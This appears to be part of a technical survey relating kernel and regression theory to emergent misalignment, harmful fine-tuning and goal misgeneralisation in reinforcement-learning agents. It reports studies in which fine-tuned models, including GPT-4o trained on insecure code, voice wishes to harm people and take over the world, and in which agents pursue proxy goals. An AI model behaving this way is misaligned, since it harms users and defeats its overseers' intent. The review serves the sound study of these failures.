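Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, regression with the pretrained tangent kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class:

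| Task | Fine-tuned model | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

Most of the tasks where the kernel failed had poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was only a blank and a colon, which gives the model little information about the task. On tasks where prompted fine-tuning beat the kernel by only 3 percentage points, the gap without a prompt was as large as 16 points.

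Fine-tuning may not be lazy even when a kernel matches its final score, so Malladi and colleagues also measured the two properties directly. Eight tasks consistently passed both tests. The thresholds were generous, since a linearised model passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On AG News, the kernel did well, but fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, did not show kernel behaviour. This is probably because the best-scoring runs used a larger learning rate than the task needed.

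The theory also extends to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient fine-tuning method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. At the start of training, the gradient of this correction is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, so LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. This matters below because much of the research on harmful fine-tuning uses LoRA.

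Some later work assumes the approximation holds. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), for example, treats it as empirically supported for pretrained language models and builds a training method on it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) object that earlier papers often assumed that the weights stay close to their pretrained values without measuring the consequences. They add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights and bound the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linearised version. On a grammar task, a moderate penalty reduced this gap from 1.47 to 1.12 and left accuracy at about 80%. A penalty five times stronger reduced the gap only slightly more and lowered accuracy by five percentage points. On a sentiment task, weak penalties slightly increased the gap.

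Therefore, only some fine-tuning runs show kernel behaviour. The evidence also comes from small models, and the accuracies are for new examples of the same tasks. Two learners can have similar accuracy on such examples and still differ on unfamiliar inputs, so these results do not show whether the kernel would reproduce a misgeneralisation.

### Retraining only the last layer

One kind of fine-tuning is exactly a fixed-feature regression, with no approximation. If we freeze everything except the last layer, the output is linear in the remaining weights, and the kernel is the inner product of the last hidden representations. (Theorists often make the same assumption about weak-to-strong training, in which a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels.)

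Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this to find out where in a network the reliance on a spurious feature sits. They first took an image network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on versions of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the bird in 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested it on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey:

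| Agreement in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. So the networks that relied on the background had also learned to recognise the birds. Their bird features already pushed the output the right way, but the background outweighed them.

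The minimum-norm solution of the wolf example has the same structure. At s = 3 the weights are 0.1 for the animal and 0.3 for the snow. Without snow, the output is 0.1 for a wolf and −0.1 for a husky, so both outputs are small but have the right sign. In the rich limit the animal's weight is zero, so the output without snow would be zero for both animals. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output on a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately. Both observations fit a kernel learner better than the rich limit, though they do not show that training was lazy.

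Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small set in which all groups are equally large. The new layer uses logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, so it can drop features altogether. Besides the two image datasets, they tested language models on sentence pairs where negation words suggest a contradiction (MultiNLI) and on toxic comments that mention particular groups of people (CivilComments):

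| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the problem lies mainly in the weights on the features rather than missing features. If so, the regression theory of spurious features applies to the last layer of a real network, with learned representations in place of raw inputs. Adding balanced examples has the same effect on that layer as adding the single husky in snow had on the two-weight regression.

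The conclusion has exceptions. In one set of experiments without pretraining, each image had an easy handwritten digit on top and a harder picture on the bottom, which determined the label. When the digit and the picture always agreed in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the core feature, the bottom picture, well if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. The XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar describes a similar case.

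Other preferences also depend on earlier layers. When texture and shape conflict, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on images without their natural texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. The method also requires someone to know the spurious feature and label the groups.

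### Harmful fine-tuning as a test case

Emergent misalignment is a stranger failure and a harder test for kernels. It occurs when a language model is fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts the first known case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world. Most of the effect disappeared when the prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

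*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. The researchers studied 12 pairings of a model with a harmful dataset, covering insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. For each pairing, they ran the original model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts from real users, and recorded its internal activations. They measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. Another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

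The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also changed the format of datasets but not their content, for example by turning medical advice into code. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Data in the form of advice, which resembles the test questions, led to more misaligned answers.

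A kernel learner would behave like this under simple assumptions. Suppose that each of n training examples pushes the model towards harmful answers with the same strength c, and that the kernel is the inner product of the activations h. The total push on a new prompt x is then

Σᵢ c·h(x)·h(xᵢ) = nc·h(x)·h̄,

where h̄ is the average activation of the training prompts. The effect depends only on the prompt's similarity to that average, and a change of format weakens the effect by moving the average away from the test prompts.

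The result is consistent with a kernel picture, but Li and colleagues did not fit or test a kernel model. Their distance compares activations on prompts, whereas a tangent kernel compares gradients, which also depend on the answers. The distance also predicts only which prompts should get more harmful answers than others, not how harmful an answer will be. The choice of distance can matter too. For a Gemma model trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a correlation of the opposite sign, because the activations differed much more in length than in direction.

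The figure of −0.73 also makes the relationship look tighter than it is for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20. The correlation was negative in many layers, and they reported the layer where it was strongest. Averaging removes most of the noise, so if the relationship is linear and the noise independent, a correlation of −0.23 across individual prompts becomes about −0.73 across groups of 20.

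Distance barely predicted harmfulness when the prompts differed only slightly. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but in three models the correlation between harmfulness and distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. Li and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 using a single direction in the original model's activations, which they found by ridge regression on the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores. This is a regression on fixed features, but it uses the outcomes that a kernel theory would have to predict from the training data alone.

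Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came even closer to a random-feature model. They projected each test prompt's activations onto 150 random directions, squared the results and used a linear regression to predict how well-behaved the fine-tuned model's answers were scored. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores. Because this regression was also fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores, it shows that the starting network contains relevant information, but not that a fixed kernel turns that information into misbehaviour.

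Zhang and colleagues then compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The activations for training and test prompts had shifted in similar directions, and by one measure the shifts were more similar when the activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning. A kernel learner would also produce this pattern. But the activations moved, which does not happen in the infinite-width kernel limit, so a kernel account requires the assumption that the movement was small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

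*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these patterns. Differences in answer length largely explained why fine-tuned models at first seemed to recover after only a few well-behaved examples.

### Why the general rule wins

The distances do not explain why the model learns to be harmful in general rather than only about medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) compares the general and narrow solutions. A model can learn the narrow solution if training adds a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from a reference. But the general solution has lower loss, is more robust to perturbations and has more influence on the model's predictions for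 pretraining text. Experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey.

A fixed kernel could produce much of this. Let x₂ stand for a harmful answer and x₁ for a medical question. If every training question is medical, x₁ is a frozen input, and the minimum-norm fit again divides the output between the general rule x₂ and the narrow rule x₁x₂ in proportion to their eigenvalues. If the general rule's eigenvalue is nine times larger, it gets 90% of the output. With a ridge penalty or limited training, the general rule also reaches a lower loss for the same amount of weight. A KL penalty that keeps the model's behaviour steady on other topics acts like extra training examples where x₁ differs, so it favours the narrow rule.

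The difference in stability between the general and narrow solutions is harder to explain with a linear model. Under squared error, a given change δ to the weights adds ‖Φδ‖² to the training error of any exact fit, where Φ is the matrix of features, so the two solutions would be equally stable. The narrow one would be more fragile only if the perturbation grew with the size of the learned weights, or if training used another loss.

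Soligo and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge to the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues dispute that this holds in general. In one Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of about 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

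A kernel description is consistent with both results. Fine-tuning in the kernel regime moves the weights by a weighted sum of the training examples' gradients, so two datasets move the weights in similar directions only if their examples are similar under the kernel. Medical advice might be similar in this sense to financial advice but not to code. However, this explains the pattern only after the fact, since neither group computed the kernel between the datasets.

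### Late onset

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with LoRA and saved checkpoints during training. To separate emergent misalignment from the general damage that fine-tuning can cause, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one run.

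In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In both of its runs, the largest model was safe at step 8 of 40, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. For GPT-4o, which has no available checkpoints, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

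A fixed kernel also learns modes with small eigenvalues late, but every mode grows fastest at the start of training. Under squared error, a mode with eigenvalue η has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ηt) of its final value at time t. When the task's mode has reached 93%, a mode with a tenth of its eigenvalue has reached 23%. A sharp rise after a quiet period fits more naturally with features that change, as they do in the non-lazy version of George and colleagues' solvable model.

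Misalignment could also begin earlier than the measurements show. Small changes in a model's internal scores might not alter its answers until a harmful continuation becomes more likely than a harmless one, and the significance test adds a second threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this reading, because it finds that the first gradient step is already linked to broad misalignment.

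Late onset is in some tension with the work of Soligo and colleagues. If the general rule is the easier one, we would expect broad misalignment to appear with the task rather than after it. Differences in training data may partly explain this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task with medical data than with code. With the medical data, early stopping avoided the spread to untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grew steadily as training loss fell on several harmful datasets. When they varied the learning-rate schedule on financial advice, no run reached a similar or lower loss with much better behaviour.

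### Gradients before and after fine-tuning

The most relevant evidence about the tangent kernel comes from *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), which compares gradients to find training data that makes models less safe. At the starting weights, the inner product of two examples' gradients is essentially an entry of the tangent kernel.

They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and measured how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers from fine-tuned models. The results below give the probability that a random insecure example is more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one, so 0.5 means no difference:

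| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

If the kernel had been fixed, the two columns would be the same. In the Mistral model, the link between insecure code and harmful answers was absent at first and strong at the end, and the initial gradients pointed slightly the other way. This is the best evidence here that a fixed kernel fails to capture something about emergent misalignment.

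This result is not conclusive. Reddy and colleagues used only the last four blocks of each network and compressed the gradients heavily, so they might have missed a link in earlier blocks. Their measure also counts how often insecure examples score higher, whereas a kernel prediction sums the similarities over all examples. The Qwen model's score of 0.552 is far outside the range expected by chance with so many examples, and thousands of small effects in the same direction could add up to a large one.

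The other result from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* is also hard to reconcile with a simple kernel account. The paper identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases, and removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning uses existing features. But removing the same directions from the weight gradients only reduced broad misalignment to 26.6%. If these directions in the gradient were what linked insecure code to other questions, removing them should have weakened the link.

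Initial gradients are more useful for a milder problem, the loss of safety that can follow fine-tuning on harmless-looking data. Reddy and colleagues used a small model that had not seen the data to compare the gradients of 939,343 ordinary training examples with those of unsafe answers. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, training on the rest lowered the success rate of an automated attack from 38% to 30%. When a language model chose which examples to remove by reading them, the rate was 39%. The method does not use the trained network's own kernel, because the gradients came from a different model, but it shows that gradients can predict some side effects of fine-tuning.

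A direct test would be to fine-tune the linearised version of a large model on insecure code and ask it the usual questions unrelated to code. If it became misaligned on the same questions and to the same degree as an ordinarily fine-tuned model, the fixed kernel would be enough to explain the fine-tuning stage.

### What pretraining supplies

Even a successful test would not explain where the kernel came from. Suppose pretraining makes the animal four times stronger relative to the snow, so that s falls from 3 to 0.75. A kernel learner then trained on the same confounded photographs outputs −0.28 instead of 0.8 for the husky in snow, and classifies it correctly. The regression formula gives both outputs, but it takes s as an input, and s is now a product of feature learning.

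The same applies to emergent misalignment. Nothing in a tangent kernel at random weights would make a security hole in a program similar to bad medical advice, or separate insecure code written for a course from insecure code given to an unsuspecting user. A pretrained network can make these connections and distinctions because it has learned from text in which they matter. Schreiber and Goldstein gave all 12 open models the same coding examples and adjusted little besides the learning rate, yet only two became consistently misaligned. One could in principle use a kernel theory of fine-tuning to calculate that difference from the 12 starting networks, but explaining it would take a theory of how pretraining made them different.

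## Goal misgeneralisation in trained agents and what regression models leave out

Classifiers and fine-tuned language models learn from labels or example answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a reward that depends on the results, so nobody has to specify the right action. Researchers first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in agents trained this way, and regression models can explain only part of the behaviour they observed.

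### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points, the only reward, for reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play it from the screen image. The levels varied, so an agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation.

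Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins everywhere. The two groups' results differ slightly on how completely the original agents ignored the coin. In Shah and colleagues' version, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than agents that couldn't see it would have.

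Exceptions to a proxy help less when the proxy nearly works on them. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, probably because going there still brought them close to the cheese.

Shah and colleagues also produced goal misgeneralisation by changing only the length of episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced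 monster-free periods and behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200 steps.

### A true goal and a proxy goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalise goal misgeneralisation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare a true goal, which the training reward expresses, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the end of the level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from a small q in training to a larger q′ later, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

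Their first theorem applies when returns lie between 0 and 1 and training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If q is at most ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere and lose more than q′C after the shift. This is because pursuing the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so the policy's average loss in training is at most q. With q = 0.02, q′ = 1 and C = 0.9, a policy can be within 0.02 of the best average return in training and then lose more than 0.9 after the shift.

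The theorem proves only that training may select such a policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) has a similar lemma, that training in an environment ambiguous between two goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Neither result models inductive bias, so neither predicts which policy training will select.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, minimax expected regret. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the policy's return. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and training minimises regret on those. Because the policy can observe the level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including one containing only distinguishing levels.

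Regret-based training resembles upweighting minority groups, except that nobody has to identify the groups in advance. Its guarantee requires that the adversary can reach levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

### How many distinguishing levels agents needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid-worlds, varying q from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which samples levels from a fixed distribution, failed when distinguishing levels were too rare:

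| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Regret-based methods usually needed fewer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods worked at a share of 1%. The strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the exact regret, prevented the failure in all three environments at every nonzero share tested.

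An adversary that cannot compute exact regret has to estimate the best possible return from the best attempt so far. In Keys and Chests, few attempts on distinguishing levels did well by chance, so the adversary underestimated the regret there. The level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. These failures do not contradict the theorem, which assumes near-perfect optimisation.

### The coin as a regression problem

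A value function estimates how much reward an agent can expect from a state, and fitting one is a regression. Suppose one feature of a CoinRun state indicates that the agent is at the coin, and another, s times as strong in the image, indicates that it is at the end wall. In training the two features occur together, and the value there is 1. This is the same as the wolf regression, with the wall in place of the snow, so the wall feature contributes a share of s²/(1 + s²) to the predicted value. If s is greater than 1, an agent that heads for the higher predicted value will run past a coin in the middle of the level to reach the wall.

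The trained networks give this picture some support. In Langosco and colleagues' agents, the critic, which is the part of the network that estimates values, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. Monster Gridworld also fits if the presence of monsters is treated as a nearly frozen input. The minimum-norm fit then splits the value of a shield between "always" and "when monsters are present", and the agent's behaviour fell between those two extremes.

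Regression also predicts how many distinguishing levels would correct the value function. Suppose m levels show the coin and the wall apart, with value 1 at the coin and 0 at the wall. With ridge penalty λ and a very large number of ordinary levels, the coin's value is

(2m + λ/s²)/(2m + λ + λ/s²),

and the wall has the remainder. For s = 3 and λ = 10:

| Distinguishing levels m | Value of the coin | Value of the wall |
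|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The coin overtakes the wall at m = ½λ(1 − 1/s²), or about 4.4 levels here. This threshold is a number of levels, regardless of their share of the training data, so an agent trained for twice as long should need only half the share. Experiments do not support this prediction very well. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training became only slightly more robust when it ran for much longer.

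A quite different theory makes nearly the same prediction. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analysed an idealised Bayesian learner that trades regret against complexity. A policy is complex, in their sense, if few nearby weight settings do about as well. The learner prefers a simple policy with higher regret until the number of episodes n reaches a critical size n*, where n*/log n* is the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. If the simple policy has regret r on distinguishing levels and none elsewhere, the difference in regret is qr. The number of distinguishing levels needed is then

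q·n* = (difference in complexity/r)·log n*,

which grows only logarithmically with the length of training.

Elliott and colleagues trained a deep network on a version of Cheese in the Corner without internal walls. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and placed uniformly at random in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Its estimated complexity rose sharply each time its policy changed. This supports the predicted order of policies, but how the Bayesian learner relates to gradient descent remains an open problem.

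### The nearest solvable models

No published work seems to derive goal misgeneralisation exactly from a kernel or random-feature model of a reinforcement learner. The closest is a linear model in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Many of the agents had a second object as their goal in a later stage of training. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, mostly unfamiliar ones, and recorded which object it reached first.

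The choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young gave every object a score based on three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

To predict the preferences from the training history, they assume that an object's value is linear in its features φ. Training on a goal object g raises its value to a fixed target 1/τ by the smallest possible change to a short list of hidden weights. If v₀ is the value before training, the new value of any object x is

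v(x) = v₀(x) + [K(x, g)/K(g, g)]·(1/τ − v₀(g)), with K(x, g) = φ(x)·SSᵀφ(g).

This is kernel regression with a single training example, and it has the same form as the kernel formula for fine-tuning. The matrix S determines how much weight each feature gets and how much features are confused with each other.

According to the fitted matrix, training on a red cross passes 63% of the increase in value to a blue cross and 29% to a red plus sign. Training on a red diamond passes 42% to a blue diamond and 73% to a red plus sign. Shape outweighs colour for the cross because crosses are so salient, but colour outweighs shape for the diamond. The trained agents showed the same reversal.

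The model used 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents, and predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of clear-cut pairs, depending on how one treats episodes where the agent reached neither object. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the preferences of the two-stage agents far better than chance. A version that ignored the first stage did much worse.

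The main weakness is that S comes from the behaviour of trained agents. Nobody has calculated it from the network's architecture or tangent kernel, so the model describes how preferences spread between features but doesn't explain why crosses are salient. The model also assumes that the agent can reach whatever it values.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, used the tangent kernel to study Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value Q of each action in each state. Its training target is the immediate reward plus a discounted estimate of the best value available next, and that estimate comes from an earlier, frozen copy of the network. They proved that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant even though the training data keep changing, so each batch adds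 a kernel regression correction to the previous Q. They used this result to improve exploration in a small grid-world with a key and a locked door. One could also apply it to a level with a coin and a wall, but they did not study proxy goals. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) derives exact equations for policy learning with high-dimensional inputs and uses them to study questions such as delayed learning under sparse rewards.

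### What the regression leaves out

St-Arnaud and colleagues' formula takes each batch of data as given, but an agent's own choices determine which states it sees. Suppose an agent on a distinguishing level goes to the coin with probability p and otherwise to the wall. Its expected reward is p. If p is a logistic function of a trainable preference, the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5. An agent that nearly always runs to the wall therefore learns very little from the levels that would correct it. In supervised learning, a confident mistake produces a large gradient, and Barsbey and colleagues used this to explain how networks stop relying on shortcuts. When only the chosen action is rewarded, a confident mistake produces a small gradient instead, which could be one reason why longer training helped so little in Cheese on a Dish.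 Deliberate exploration reduces this problem by keeping p away from zero.

Shah and colleagues observed another feedback of this kind in an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was unskilled, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to chop less. The agent's own progress had caused the distribution shift. The error formulas for kernel learners take the shifted distribution as an input, so they could not have predicted this shift.

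A small change in values can also change an agent's actions completely. At s = 0.9 the minimum-norm solution gives the coin a value of 0.55, and at s = 1.1 it gives 0.45. The squared error changes little, but an agent that always chooses the higher value switches from collecting every coin to collecting none. Large errors can also be harmless, since a value of 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the wall produces perfect behaviour. We therefore cannot use an average error formula to determine how often an agent will choose wrongly. For the same reason, we can infer little about the weights from behaviour. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, but an agent with only a slight preference for yellow could do the same.

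A regression model has one kind of error, whereas an agent can fail because it is incompetent or because it pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues separate these failures by asking whether the agent's path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal or for a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid-world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The difference matters because competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to follow an expert partner through a course. When they replaced the partner with one that took the worst possible route, the agent followed it skilfully and scored far below a random policy.

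Even a correct theory of the value function might predict the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agents on levels where the end wall was permeable. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went straight through. The part of the network that chose actions had apparently learned "move right", while the critic had learned something closer to "reach the wall". This particular mismatch could not arise in Q-learning, which chooses actions directly from its value estimates.

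An agent's value estimates also depend on both its goals and facts about its environment. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze where only opening chests earned a reward, each chest used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys. Every key was valuable during training, so a value function that favoured keys was correct. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could not use. A regression would show an error in the value of keys, but not whether the agent wanted keys or had misjudged how many it needed.

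Planning is another difference between trained agents and regression models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions with one learned model and scores them with another. If the scoring model is biased, improving the predictions can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A planner that had learned to value the end wall could work out a route to it through doors and lifts that never appeared in training. A kernel learner has no planning step, because its output on a new state depends only on similarity to training states.

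*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own intermediate targets, and argues that an estimator that rejects unsuitable targets reduces goal misgeneralisation. Regression theory can describe the scoring model and predict which cue the planner will value, but the resulting harm also depends on what the planner can reach.

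## Alignment theory built on random features and kernels

An agent that plans well may act in ways that its human supervisors cannot judge. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms that weaker model, might help in such cases. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2023 for GPT-4 trained on labels from GPT-2. If it also happens when people supervise systems more capable than themselves, flawed supervision might be good enough.

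Most theory of the effect uses a student with fixed features, so training is a linear operation on the labels. If f is the correct labels, e the teacher's errors and T the training procedure, the student outputs T(f + e) = Tf + Te. It beats its teacher if training removes enough of e without removing too much of f. This split requires a fixed kernel, because in a network that learns its features, the labels also change the features and the two terms no longer separate.

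### A student that stops early

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, proved that weak-to-strong generalisation can occur with a pair of random-feature networks. The teacher has few features but is trained on unlimited correct labels, so only its size limits it. The student has many more features and is trained only on the teacher's outputs. Its output weights start at zero, and its training stops early.

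A short calculation shows why this can work. Suppose f has mean square 1 and is a single eigenmode of the student's kernel. The teacher outputs the closest function to f that it can represent, with squared error L. By Pythagoras, this output contains f with coefficient 1 − L, and the rest, which lies in other modes, has mean square L(1 − L). The teacher's error therefore consists of L² from shrinking f and L(1 − L) from the other modes. After training for time t, the student has copied a fraction 1 − exp(−ηt) of each mode with eigenvalue η. If the other modes have much smaller eigenvalues than f, training can stop when the student has copied most of f but little of the other modes.

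For L = 0.1, with eigenvalues 100 times smaller for the other modes and time in units of 1/η for f, the student's error is:

| Training time | Student's squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 |
| 7 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |

If a student's training never stops, the student ends with its teacher's error. Even if training stops at the best time, the student keeps the L² part of that error, because its coefficient starts at zero and can only approach the teacher's coefficient of 1 − L.

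Medvedev and colleagues proved that if the teacher's error is L, the student's error can fall to about L^1.49 for ReLU networks and L² for a linear case. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 would give a student error of about 0.001 for ReLU networks and 0.0001 for the linear case. They also proved that the student's error is at least ¾L². This bound does not cover a student that starts from a pretrained output layer, since that layer may already supply what the teacher lacks. GPT-4 was a pretrained student, so the bound may not apply to the case that motivated the theory.

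*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that ReLU networks can also reach L² if the target is a single spherical harmonic, which is the counterpart on a sphere of a fixed-degree polynomial. With d inputs, a target of degree 2 and d³ teacher features, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². The result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, an assumption that agrees closely with the paper's simulations. When the target mixes several degrees, the gain can be smaller because different parts of the target need different stopping times.

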